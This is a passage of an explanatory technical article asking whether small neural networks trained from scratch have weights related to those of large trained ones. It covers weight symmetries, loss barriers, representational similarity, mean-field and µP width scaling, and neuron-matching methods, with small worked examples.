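# Do small neural networks trained from scratch learn weights related to those of large trained networks?

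## How weights of networks of different sizes can be compared

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small, similar units. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the function does some task well. Developers often want the same design in more than one size, because small networks cost less to run. A small network can be trained from scratch, starting with random weights, or it can start as a cut-down copy of a large trained network. Whether the small and large networks have related weights depends largely on what "related" means, because two lists of weights can differ in every entry and still describe the same function.

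### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer. Their weights form a matrix with one row per neuron, and their outputs, or activations, are the inputs of the next layer. A layer's width is its number of neurons. In convolutional networks, a design for images, width is the number of channels. In transformers, the design behind today's language models, width also refers to the number of dimensions of the vectors passed between layers.

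Training begins with random initialisation, in which a random number generator fills the matrices with small independent values, often from a normal distribution. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient training repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, works out for each weight whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Two runs of the same procedure differ in their initial weights and in the order of their examples, and nothing in the procedure makes the seventh neuron of one run correspond to the seventh neuron of the other.

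### Ways of making a small network

Training from scratch means running this whole procedure at the small size, from new random weights, with nothing taken from another trained network.

Pruning removes parts of a large trained network, called the parent. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero but keeps the shape of each layer, and a mask of zeros and ones records which weights remain. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels, layers or attention heads (the parallel sub-units of a transformer layer), which leaves a smaller dense network. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did both to Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 dimensions. At a pruning ratio of 50%, a structured method that ranks channels by the size of their activations left 32 layers of width 3,072. An unstructured method kept all the original dimensions and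 set half of the entries to zero. Both pruned models were then retrained, so the weights they inherited from the parent could change.

Low-rank factorisation replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while a 4,096 by 512 matrix and a 512 by 4,096 matrix together hold about 4.2 million. The product has rank at most 512, so it usually only approximates the original.

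Distillation trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs, and sometimes the internal activations, of a large "teacher" network. This transfers the teacher's behaviour but not its weights, unless the student is also initialised from the teacher.

### Why subtracting weights fails

The obvious way to compare two networks of equal size is to subtract one list of weights from the other. A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show what goes wrong:

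f(x) = a₁·relu(w₁·x) + a₂·relu(w₂·x)

Each ReLU neuron has an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight a. Let network A have the (w, a) pairs (1, 2) and (−3, 1), and let network B have the same pairs in the other order. The order of the neurons doesn't change the sum of their outputs, so A and B compute the same function. Both give 2 at x = 1 and 3 at x = −1. Yet their weight lists differ in every entry.

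Averaging the two lists does real damage. Both neurons of the average have w = −1 and a = 1.5. At x = 1 both are silent, and the output is 0 instead of 2. (At x = −1 the average happens to give the correct 3, so a test on negative inputs alone would miss the fault.)

Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. This property is called permutation symmetry. When one layer is reordered, the next layer's weights must be rearranged to match. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) write this in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* as W′ₗ = πₗ·Wₗ·πₗ₋₁ᵀ, where Wₗ is the weight matrix of layer l. The permutation matrix πₗ puts the rows in the new order of layer l's neurons, and πₗ₋₁ᵀ puts the columns in the new order of the layer below. A layer of ten neurons has 10!, or about 3.6 million, equivalent orders.

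Neurons in a ReLU network can be rescaled as well as reordered without changing the output. For any positive number c, relu(c·z) = c·relu(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the output the same. For example, a neuron with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 2 can become one with weights 10 and 0.2. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! orders and d free scaling factors for a layer of d neurons. Sigmoid and tanh neurons can't be rescaled this way, though flipping the sign of all of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights also preserves the output. Because of rescaling, the size of a single weight has no fixed meaning in a ReLU network. Many pruning methods remove the smallest weights, but rescaling can change which weights are smallest without changing the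 function the network computes.

The weights of other components can be changed in more ways without changing what the network computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known cases. When two matrices are multiplied with no nonlinearity in between, any invertible matrix g and its inverse can be inserted between them without changing the product, because W₂·W₁ = (W₂·g⁻¹)·(g·W₁). This applies to the two factors of a low-rank factorisation, so their individual entries are arbitrary even when their product is fixed. It also applies to the query and key matrices of an attention head, which determine how strongly one position in a text draws on another.

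### Alignment and the loss barrier

One therefore has to undo the symmetries as far as possible before comparing weights. Alignment means applying function-preserving changes, such as reordering neurons, to bring two networks' weights as close together as possible. For A and B, a single swap reduces the difference to zero. For real networks, finding the best reordering is computationally hard and the available algorithms only approximate it, so a poor match can mean either that the networks differ or that the algorithm missed a better reordering.

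Trained networks never match exactly, and a remaining distance between weights is hard to interpret on its own. The usual test is to walk in a straight line from one weight setting to the other and watch the loss. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define the loss barrier between weight settings θ_A and θ_B as

barrier = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [ L(λ·θ_A + (1−λ)·θ_B) − (λ·L(θ_A) + (1−λ)·L(θ_B)) ]

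where L is the loss. The first term is the loss at a point on the line and the second is what one would expect from the losses at the two ends. Take squared error on a single example, x = 1 with wanted output 2. Networks A and B both have loss 0. For every λ between one quarter and three quarters both incoming weights on the line are negative, the output is 0 and the loss is 4. So the barrier is 4, between two networks that compute the same function. After the swap it is 0.

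Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) defined the barrier slightly differently, as the highest error on the line minus the mean error of its two ends, and counted two networks as connected if it was under 2%. They trained pairs of image classifiers from identical initial weights, varying only the order and random distortion of the examples. In all but the smallest network, error on the line between the two trained networks rose to the level of random guessing. But when they copied ResNet-20, a small image classifier, after 3% of its training and then trained the copies separately, the two copies ended up connected.

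A low barrier shows only that the loss stays low along the straight line between two weight settings, which can still be quite different. The test also needs two lists of weights of the same length. To compare networks of different widths, researchers must first pad the narrower one with neurons that contribute nothing, or embed its vectors in a larger space by a transformation that preserves its function. Theus and colleagues derive such an embedding for transformers.

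### Comparing activations instead

Another way round the problem of unequal widths is to leave the weights aside and compare what the layers do to a common set of inputs. Feed the same n inputs to both networks and record the activations of one layer in each, as a matrix X with n rows and one column per neuron, and a matrix Y with n rows and possibly a different number of columns. After subtracting each column's mean, centred kernel alignment, or CKA, in its linear form is

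CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced the measure to this field in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). It amounts to drawing up, for each network, an n-by-n table of how similar each pair of inputs looks to that layer, and then comparing the two tables. The tables have the same size whatever the widths. Reordering the neurons leaves them untouched, so nobody has to match neurons first. The score runs from 0 to 1, and for A and B it is 1.

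CKA also stays the same when the activations are rotated or all scaled by the same factor. It can change when single neurons are rescaled, even though a ReLU network can still compute the same function after such rescaling. Kornblith and colleagues accept this deliberately, because an index unaffected by both rotations and single-neuron rescaling would be unaffected by any invertible linear change. They prove that such an index cannot distinguish between any two full-rank representations when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are input examples.

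*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such scores can depend on arbitrary details of parameterisation in networks with one hidden layer. It scores two networks by the correlation between their similarity tables, a measure closely related to CKA. Suppose network A is given a third neuron with input weight w = 100 and output weight a = 0. The neuron contributes nothing to the output, but for positive inputs its activation is so much larger than the others that it largely determines the table. By adding, duplicating and rescaling neurons in such ways, Theiss and colleagues build networks that compute the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables. They prove that for ReLU networks the range of attainable scores grows with network width until it reaches limits that do not depend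 on the function.

Their theorem describes what the symmetries permit, not what gradient training produces. They also show that the ambiguity can be removed. Under conditions they state, the equivalent weight settings with the smallest sum of squared weights all share one similarity table, even across widths. A small and a large network can therefore score low while computing the same function, or score high while computing different ones, but neither case need be common in practice.

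### Five levels of relation

Claims that two networks are "the same inside" can mean at least five things, which run roughly from the strongest to the weakest.

1. Same values in the same coordinates. Each weight of one network equals the weight at the corresponding position in the other. Between different sizes this requires a record of which positions correspond, which pruning supplies and independent training does not.
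2. Same values after alignment. The weights agree once reordering, rescaling and the other function-preserving changes have done their work. When widths differ, the neurons of the small network can at most match a subset of the large one's.
3. Same distribution of neurons. Treat each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its incoming and outgoing weights, so that a layer becomes a cloud of points. Two layers are related in this sense if their clouds look like samples, perhaps of different sizes, from one distribution.
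4. Same features or algorithm. Both networks compute the same intermediate quantities, or go through the same steps to reach an answer, whatever neurons carry them. CKA gives a coarse reading of the first half of this.
5. Same outputs. The networks give the same answers to the same inputs.

Weights that are equal in the same coordinates are also equal after alignment. For two whole networks of the same architecture, equality in the same coordinates also implies all the later kinds of similarity. Equality after alignment does too, as long as the neurons are put on a common scale before their distribution or features are compared. The networks must be whole because a pruned network shares only some of its parent's weights. Deleting the neuron (−3, 1) from network A leaves the remaining weights unchanged but lowers the output at x = −1 from 3 to 0.

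Networks A and B have the same values only after their coordinates are aligned. Alignment can also make inherited weights recognisable when only the developer has the record of their positions. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) matched weights across models with different hidden dimensions and identified the blocks of Llama-3.1-8B that probably supplied the starting weights of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. Meta had reported making both smaller models by pruning.

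Two layers of 100 and 10,000 neurons drawn independently from the same continuous distribution will have no neurons in common. However, if each is the only hidden layer of a network whose output is an average over its neurons, the two networks will give nearly equal outputs, with a gap that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the smaller width. Similar histograms of individual weights are far less informative because they don't show which incoming weights are paired with which outgoing weights. For example, network A, with the pairs (1, 2) and (−3, 1), has the same incoming and outgoing weights as a network with the pairs (1, 1) and (−3, 2), but on the same two inputs A gives 2 and 3 while the other network gives 1 and 6.

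Two networks can have the same features but different distributions of neurons. For example, splitting A's neuron (1, 2) into two neurons (1, 1) keeps the features and the function but raises the share of neurons with w = 1 from a half to two thirds. Networks with the same features can also compute different functions, since changing A's outgoing weights while keeping its incoming ones changes the function but not the features. If two networks use the same complete algorithm, from input to answer, their outputs are the same.

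Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that different outputs imply different representations at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Networks with similar outputs can still have different representations. Theiss and colleagues give a small example using XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Gradient training found six distinct two-neuron solutions in two families, and the similarity tables of solutions from different families were nearly uncorrelated.

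Zhao and colleagues review theorems from the early 1990s showing that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function must have the same architecture and the same weights, up to reordering and sign flips. ReLU networks can compute the same function with weights that are not related by reordering or rescaling. For example, relu(w·x + b) is zero everywhere for both (w, b) = (0, 0) and (w, b) = (0, −1). All these theorems assume that the networks agree exactly on every possible input, or on a suitable set of inputs, whereas experiments measure approximate agreement on a test set. Klabunde and colleagues warn that easy test inputs can make functionally different models look alike.

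Two networks can be equally accurate without producing the same outputs, let alone having related weights. For example, two classifiers that each get 90 of 100 test images right can disagree on as many as 20 of them.

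## The distribution of neurons in narrow and wide networks

According to the mean-field theory of training, the neurons that gradient descent produces in narrow and wide layers are smaller and larger samples from the same distribution. The theory describes infinitely wide networks and requires initial weights and learning rates to change with width in a particular way. Its accuracy for networks of ordinary width depends on the task and the length of training.

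### Training as the movement of a cloud of points

Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons and write its output as an average:

f(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ aᵢ·σ(wᵢ·x)

Here wᵢ is the list of incoming weights of neuron i, aᵢ is its outgoing weight and σ is the nonlinearity. Each neuron is a point (wᵢ, aᵢ) in a space whose dimension depends on the number of inputs but not on N. Before training, the points are independent draws from some distribution ρ. As N grows, the average approaches an integral over that distribution:

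f(x) = ∫ a·σ(w·x) dρ(w, a)

Now take one step of gradient descent on a single example with wanted output y and loss ½(f(x) − y)². The gradient with respect to wᵢ is

(1/N) · (f(x) − y) · aᵢ · σ′(wᵢ·x) · x

where σ′ is the slope of σ. The factor 1/N appears because each neuron supplies only one Nth of the output, and the mean-field recipe cancels it by multiplying the learning rate by N. One step then moves wᵢ by −η·(f(x) − y)·aᵢ·σ′(wᵢ·x)·x and aᵢ by −η·(f(x) − y)·σ(wᵢ·x), where η is a constant. Neither expression contains N any more. Suppose a ReLU neuron has w = 1 and a = 2, the input is x = 1, the output is too high by 0.5, and η = 0.1. The step takes w to 0.9 and a to 1.95, whether the layer has 100 neurons or 10,000.

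A neuron's training step depends on the other neurons only through the error f(x) − y. If two networks of widths 100 and 10,000 start with neurons sampled from the same distribution, their outputs are nearly equal, and so are their errors. Neurons that start with the same weights therefore take nearly the same step. Afterwards, the two sets of neurons are still, to a good approximation, samples from a common distribution, so the same reasoning applies to the next step. On this account, training moves a distribution, and width only determines how many neurons sample it. Small differences carry over from step to step, though, so the argument weakens as training gets longer.

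The neurons may also stop being independent if training continues indefinitely. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that neurons in a one-hidden-layer network remain independent at any fixed training time as the width goes to infinity. It also cites a result suggesting that this fails when training time grows without limit. In that result, gradient descent eventually approximates the target better than the same number of independently drawn neurons would, so the trained neurons can no longer be independent.

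### The lazy limit and what µP changes

One can also divide the sum by √N instead of N, which keeps the output of a random network at roughly the same size for every width. Suppose that training has to change the output by 1 and that all neurons contribute equally. With division by N, each neuron's term aᵢ·σ(wᵢ·x) has to change by 1 at every width. With division by √N, each term has to change by only 1/√N, which is 0.1 at width 100 and 0.01 at width 10,000.

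In the second case the weights of a very wide network hardly leave their initial values. This is the lazy limit, or kernel limit. The hidden features stay as random initialisation left them, and a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), governs how the outputs change during training. Narrow and wide lazy networks do have hidden weights from the same distribution, but it is the one the random number generator supplied, so the match has nothing to do with the task. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) recalls an experiment on word analogies in which accuracy was close to zero in the NTK limit, because the word vectors were still random, and clearly above zero in a limit that allows features to change. (The same paper argues that one can define features differently, so that even lazy networks have features that evolve.)

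The maximal update parameterisation, µP, extends the mean-field scaling to deep networks. According to *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), Yang and Hu derived it by searching for scaling rules under which features keep changing at infinite width. The table below gives the rules for fully connected networks listed in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026), where n is the width and d is the number of inputs. Each entry also has a constant that the developer may choose. SGD is plain gradient descent on small batches, and AdamW is a common variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

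| Weights | Initial variance (standard / µP) | SGD learning rate (standard / µP) | AdamW learning rate (standard / µP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 1/d / 1/d | constant / n | constant / constant |
| Hidden layers | 1/n / 1/n | constant / constant | constant / 1/n |
| Output layer | 1/n / 1/n² | constant / 1/n | constant / 1/n |

Widening a network from 256 to 1,024 neurons per layer halves the typical size of an initial output weight under standard parameterisation and divides it by four under µP. With AdamW, µP also divides the learning rate of the hidden and output layers by four. The rules don't constrain any single network. As Ma and colleagues point out, one can always pick the constants so that standard parameterisation and µP coincide at one width, but the two then differ at every other width.

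Whether wide networks are lazy under standard parameterisation depends on the learning rate. According to *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs* (2025), features explode with width under standard parameterisation if the learning rate is well tuned. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) trained fully connected networks with a learning rate that shrank with width n as 1/√n. The hidden layers learned features at the same rate at every width, but the input layer learned less as the network got wider. Narrow and wide networks trained this way therefore differ in which layers have learned anything, so there is little reason to expect one distribution of neurons to describe both.

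### The widths at which behaviour becomes consistent

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested whether networks of practical size behave like the infinitely wide limit of µP. They trained the same architectures at several widths on tasks of increasing difficulty. Versions of ResNet-18 classified images from CIFAR-5m, the easiest task, with five million small images, and from ImageNet, with photographs in 1,000 classes. A four-layer transformer filled in masked words in Wikitext-103, a body of text. In the main experiments, the networks saw each example only once, or saw heavily altered copies of it, so that memorisation would not affect the comparison.

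They tracked the loss, the score each network gave to the correct answer on individual test examples, and the largest curvature of the loss. Inside the networks they recorded attention matrices, the similarity tables that CKA compares, and preactivations, which are the sums that neurons pass to the nonlinearity. Preactivations allow neurons in deep networks of different widths to be compared. A neuron in the second hidden layer has one incoming weight for every neuron in the first, so its list of weights is longer in a wider network, but its preactivations on a fixed set of inputs form a list of the same length at any width. Mean-field theory predicts that, across the neurons of a layer, these lists of preactivations behave like independent draws from one distribution that doesn't depend on the random seed.

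Vyas and colleagues counted a quantity as consistent if, beyond some width, its values all fell within a small interval. On CIFAR-5m, networks with about 128 channels stayed close to the limit for a whole pass through the data. On ImageNet, networks needed about 512 channels to stay close for four passes, and the transformer trained on Wikitext-103 needed vectors of about 4,000 dimensions. Developers use all of these widths in practice. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has vectors of up to 12,288 dimensions.

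The preactivations are the most direct evidence about the distribution of neurons. Before training, their histograms were bell-shaped, as expected from random weights. After training on CIFAR-5m, they were clearly not bell-shaped but still nearly coincided across widths, so this agreement can't be left over from initialisation. But a histogram for one input shows only a one-dimensional projection of the cloud of neurons. The similarity tables, which add information about pairs of inputs, also converged as width increased. Together, these results are good evidence for shared features and somewhat weaker evidence that the full distributions of neurons agree.

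The agreement broke down gradually on the harder tasks. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, loss curves for different widths coincided early on, and then the narrower networks fell behind one after another. Vyas and colleagues saw a smaller version of this pattern in GPT-2-style language models trained on web text. The width needed to stay close to the limit therefore rises with training time. Late in training, the losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 followed the curve C·N^(−β) + D with constants C, β and D. The standard theory of corrections to the infinite-width limit predicts β = 1 for every task, but the fitted exponents clearly differed from 1 and varied between tasks. So a limit seems to exist, but the usual small corrections don't describe how a narrow network departs from it after long training.

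Networks of different widths behaved less alike when they were trained repeatedly on the same data. On a subset of 200,000 CIFAR-5m images, training loss differed even between the widest networks, though their test performance converged. When Vyas and colleagues gave half the images in a set of 50,000 wrong labels, test performance also differed between widths.

Vyas and colleagues also did not see this consistency in other parameterisations. They set up a four-layer convolutional network so that µP and NTK parameterisation coincided at width 128, and then widened it. In NTK parameterisation, the wider networks learned more slowly because their features changed less. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) derives the same effect for networks without nonlinearities, where feature updates shrink as one over the square root of the width in NTK parameterisation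 but stay constant in mean-field parameterisation. Under standard parameterisation, Vyas and colleagues' widest transformers failed to learn because a learning rate that suited narrow networks was too high for them.

### The bias of narrower width

Narrow networks vary more from one random seed to another than wide ones do. If that were their only shortcoming, averaging their outputs would fix it. With one hidden layer, the average output of ten networks with 100 neurons each is the output of a single network with 1,000 neurons. If those neurons were independent draws from the distribution that a wide network learns, the combined network should perform about as well as one trained at width 1,000. More generally, if a narrow network's output equaled the wide network's output plus an error that averages to zero over random seeds, a large enough ensemble of narrow networks would reproduce the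 wide network's output.

Vyas and colleagues compared ensembles of this kind with single networks. They split the shortfall of a narrow network into variance, which an ensemble removes, and the remainder, which they call the bias of narrower width. Both were small at large widths. At narrower widths averaging helped, but the bias was much larger than the variance, and a single wide network did better than an ensemble of narrow ones. The gap was larger on the harder tasks. On ImageNet the benefit of adding networks had levelled off by an ensemble of three, so the shortfall wasn't due to having too few networks.

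The narrow networks therefore depart from the wide one in a common direction. To find out why, Vyas and colleagues turned to small three-layer networks that learned a quadratic function in the lazy regime, where the loss has a simple form:

loss(t) = Σₖ cₖ²·exp(−2λₖ·t)

The kernel splits the target function into components. Component k has size cₖ, and the network learns it at rate λₖ. Narrowing the network hardly changed the rates, but it moved more of the target into components with low rates. For example, suppose there are only two components, with rates 1 and 0.1, and the fast one holds 90% of the squared target in a wide network and 80% in a narrow one. At t = 3 the wide network's loss is 0.057 and the narrow one's is 0.112. The shift is present in the average kernel of the narrow networks, so averaging doesn't remove it. The ResNets trained on CIFAR-5m showed the same pattern at the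 end of training, with similar rates at all widths but less of the target in the quickly learned components of the narrower networks.

The lazy experiment shows that two deep networks can have weights from the same distribution and still differ systematically in what they compute. Weights hardly move in that regime, so at every width they kept essentially the distribution of the random initialisation, yet the bias still appeared. In a deep network, each layer works on a finite sample from the layer below, and the average result of several such layers in sequence differs from what infinitely many neurons would give. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* likewise finds that limited width biases a network's predictions and slows training, even without nonlinearities. In networks that learn features, the weight distributions can also diverge, because each neuron's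 update depends on an error that the narrow width has already altered.

### Drawing new weights from a trained network's statistics

If trained layers are samples from a distribution, a network should still work when its weights are replaced with new ones drawn from the same distribution. Guth and colleagues tested this with what they call the rainbow model. The main obstacle is that layers depend on one another. Two networks whose first layers are different samples produce different activations, so a second layer that works with one fails with the other. In wide networks, however, the similarity tables of the two first layers are nearly equal, so a rotation can nearly turn one set of activations into the other. Guth and colleagues propose that the distribution of second-layer weights rotates with the activations, and that the same happens in each later layer.

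In the simplest version, each distribution is a Gaussian centred on zero, so its covariance determines it completely. The covariance is C = WᵀW/d, where W is the layer's weight matrix and d is the number of neurons. It measures how strongly the neurons' weights vary along each direction of the layer's input.

1. Compute the covariance of every layer of a trained network.
2. Draw new first-layer weights from a Gaussian with the first covariance.
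3. Feed the training images through the new layer and find the rotation that brings its activations closest to those of the trained network.
4. Rotate the second covariance accordingly, draw the second layer from it, and repeat for the layers above.
5. Rotate the trained network's final classifier to fit the new activations, or retrain it.

Aligning neurons with these rotations is a looser match than reordering them. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating a layer's neurons, unlike reordering them, generally changes the function. Two networks can therefore be related under the rainbow model even when no reordering makes their neurons match.

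The main test used scattering networks with seven hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. These networks have fixed filters for spatial patterns, and training sets only the weights that combine channels. Guth and colleagues replaced every hidden weight with a new one, drawn at random using covariances from a single trained network. At the largest width, the trained network was 92% accurate, while the network with redrawn weights reached 85%, or 89% with a retrained classifier. Most comparable methods with unlearned features stay below 83%, though the paper mentions one that reaches 90%. The redrawn networks approximated the trained ones poorly when narrow, and the approximation improved steadily with width.

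Guth and colleagues also trained smaller scattering networks with three hidden layers, ten at each width, and found that, after rotation, the estimated covariances approached a common limit as width grew. In a layer of 128 neurons, removing all but about 30 directions did not harm accuracy. They also followed single neurons through the training of the seven-layer network. Training mostly stretched the whole cloud of neurons along a few directions and left their relative positions almost unchanged, so undoing the stretch at the end practically recovered the initial random weights. Training these networks therefore changes the covariance, while each neuron's place in the cloud depends on the initial draw.

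Guth and colleagues used standard parameterisation and did not adjust the learning rate for width, so some convergence across widths can evidently occur outside µP. But the Gaussian version of their model applies only in limited cases. It failed for scattering networks trained on ImageNet at the widths people use. Ordinary convolutional networks also learn spatial filters selective for particular orientations and frequencies, which a single Gaussian can't produce. A richer distribution might, but they did not verify the model beyond covariances. They also ran a weaker test on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, comparing activations after rotation. The mismatch shrank with width in most layers, but in the last few it was still about as large as the activations.

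### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) compares weight matrices by their singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs along different directions. Reordering or rotating neurons doesn't change these values. Before training, they form a continuous band whose shape follows from the randomness of the weights. As ResNets with µP scaling learned CIFAR-10, the band stayed in place and a few larger values rose above it. These values emerged at nearly the same times and reached nearly the same sizes at widths of 256 and 2,048. Singular values give the sizes of the stretches that the rainbow covariances describe but not their directions, so matching singular values are necessary for a shared covariance but not sufficient.

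On ImageNet and in GPT-style language models, training reshaped the whole band. Lauditi and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible outputs. In a simplified linear model with many outputs, they show that the edge of the band still converges once networks are wide enough. They also note that the usual infinite-width theory holds the number of training steps fixed as width grows. This theory suits CIFAR-10 but overestimates performance when the amount of data is large relative to model size.

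Ma and colleagues trained a metanetwork, a network that takes another network's weights as its input, on narrow networks only, then tested it on wider ones trained independently from scratch. In one task, each input network encoded a single image, and the metanetwork predicted the image's class from the weights. In the other, it predicted the test accuracy of small convolutional networks. The best metanetwork scored almost as well on µP-trained networks up to 42 times wider as it did on narrow ones. On networks trained under standard parameterisation, its performance declined with width, even though the narrow training networks were the same in both cases. A metanetwork with a conventional design transferred less well.

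For µP networks with one hidden layer, Ma and colleagues prove that the trained neurons behave like independent draws from a single distribution that doesn't depend on width. Under standard parameterisation, the suitably normalised size of the weights grows as the square root of the width at initialisation, so there is no common limit. For deeper networks, they prove only that a metanetwork's expected error converges across widths for certain targets, not that the weights become close. The metanetwork's success in the experiments doesn't require the whole distribution to be the same across widths either, because a metanetwork can predict accuracy from fairly coarse statistics of the weights.

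Much of the recent evidence for language models concerns loss rather than weights. Vyas and colleagues had cautioned that their findings applied to a fixed training time, whereas larger models are commonly trained for longer. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) examines models trained in this more common way. It finds that when the loss curves of models of different sizes are rescaled to meet at the end of training, the whole curves nearly coincide, both for fully connected networks and for a transformer trained on chess. The remaining differences are mostly of the kind that changing the random seed produces. The curves no longer match when the learning rate or other settings are scaled poorly, which fits the idea that models of different sizes train similarly when their settings are scaled correctly. But networks with quite different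 weights could have the same loss curves.

*Sliding Networks* (Zhou and Bordelon, 2026) describes a family of deep networks in which, according to the limit theory, one can move computation between width and depth without changing the limit. Experiments with fully connected residual networks supported the theory, but language models regrouped in this way at a fixed number of parameters still differed in performance.

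## Matching the neurons of independently trained networks

If two trained layers are samples from one distribution, many neurons in one layer should have a rough counterpart in the other. Alignment algorithms search for these counterparts and reorder one network's neurons to match the other's. Researchers then test the match by measuring how much the loss rises along the straight line between the two networks' weights, a rise called the loss barrier. For several years they took a low barrier after reordering as a sign that both networks had reached nearly the same weights. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that the barrier can also disappear when the two sets of weights are so different that they hardly interfere with each other.

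### Matching as an assignment problem

Weight matching chooses the order of network B's neurons that brings its weights closest to those of network A. If Aₗ and Bₗ are the weight matrices of layer l, it maximises

Σₗ ⟨Aₗ, πₗ·Bₗ·πₗ₋₁ᵀ⟩

where πₗ reorders layer l of network B, and ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. The network's inputs and outputs keep their order. Reordering doesn't change the overall size of B's weights, so the order with the largest sum is also the one with the smallest squared distance.

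Each πₗ affects two terms of the sum, because a neuron has incoming weights in one matrix and outgoing weights in the next. Since the best order for all layers at once is too hard to compute, the usual way out is to solve one layer at a time. With the order of all other layers held fixed, the matrix

Sₗ = Aₗ·πₗ₋₁·Bₗᵀ + Aₗ₊₁ᵀ·πₗ₊₁·Bₗ₊₁

gives a score for every possible pair of neurons in layer l, one from each network. Choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score is a linear assignment problem, like giving each of n workers one of n jobs, and standard algorithms solve it exactly. The procedure then moves to another layer and keeps going round until no order changes. It can settle on a good solution that isn't the best one.

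Networks A and B from the first section have only one hidden layer, so a single assignment is enough. A has the neurons (1, 2) and (−3, 1), and B has the same two in the other order. With B's order unchanged, both pairs match (1, 2) with (−3, 1), and each scores 1·(−3) + 2·1 = −1, for a total of −2. Swapping B's neurons pairs identical neurons, which score 5 and 10, for a total of 15, so the algorithm swaps them.

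Activation matching compares neurons by their activations rather than their weights. Both networks process the same inputs, and the score of a pair is the correlation between the two neurons' activations. Each layer is a separate assignment problem because the comparison doesn't depend on how the neighbouring layers are ordered. The method needs data, though, and two neurons with different weights can respond alike to those data. Learned matching, which takes more computation, uses gradient descent to find the alignment that gives the averaged network the lowest loss.

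A high barrier after reordering doesn't prove that two networks are unrelated, because reordering doesn't account for other symmetries, such as rescaling. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) derives cases in which the barrier between two minima of the loss has no upper limit. Rescaling can produce a large barrier even with a single ReLU neuron, where there is nothing to reorder. A neuron with input weight 1 and output weight 2 computes the same function as one with input weight 100 and output weight 0.02. Averaging their weights gives 50.5 and 1.01, so at x = 1 the averaged neuron outputs about 51 instead of 2.

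A barrier between two networks can still reflect a real difference in how they work. Zhao and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which language models without a linear connection used different strategies to generalise, and other work that linked the lack of a connection to networks relying on different attributes of the input.

### How barriers fell between 2015 and 2023

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) matched neurons across image classifiers by correlating their activations. Only some features recurred reliably across networks.

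Singh and Jaggi's *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* (2020) used matching to merge networks. Optimal transport finds a plan for moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement of mass. The paper treated each layer as a distribution in which every neuron carries an equal share of the mass. If two layers have equal width, an optimal plan can pair their neurons one to one. If the widths differ, the plan has to split or combine neurons. For example, when one layer has four neurons and the other has two, each neuron in the narrow layer receives mass equal to that of two neurons in the wide layer. This condenses the wide layer to the narrow width, so the two can be averaged. But combining neurons that are not copies of each other generally changes what the wide network computes, so this is a looser relation than alignment by function-preserving changes. According to Theus and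 colleagues, fusion outperformed plain averaging and came close to an ensemble after some further training.

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues made the bolder conjecture that if networks are wide enough, some reordering will almost always remove the barrier between two solutions that gradient training finds. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), which introduced the layer-by-layer weight matching described above, supported the conjecture with experiments. On CIFAR-10, reordering lowered the barrier enough only after they widened ResNet-20 by a factor of 32 and VGG-16, another image classifier, by a factor of four. Widening also improved the accuracy of merged ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet.

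One common explanation was that a wider layer has more possible orderings of its neurons, so at least one is more likely to be a good match. Mean-field theory suggests a related reason, since two large samples from one distribution are easier to pair up than two small ones. Ferbach and colleagues later proved in the mean-field setting that wide networks with one hidden layer become linearly connected after alignment.

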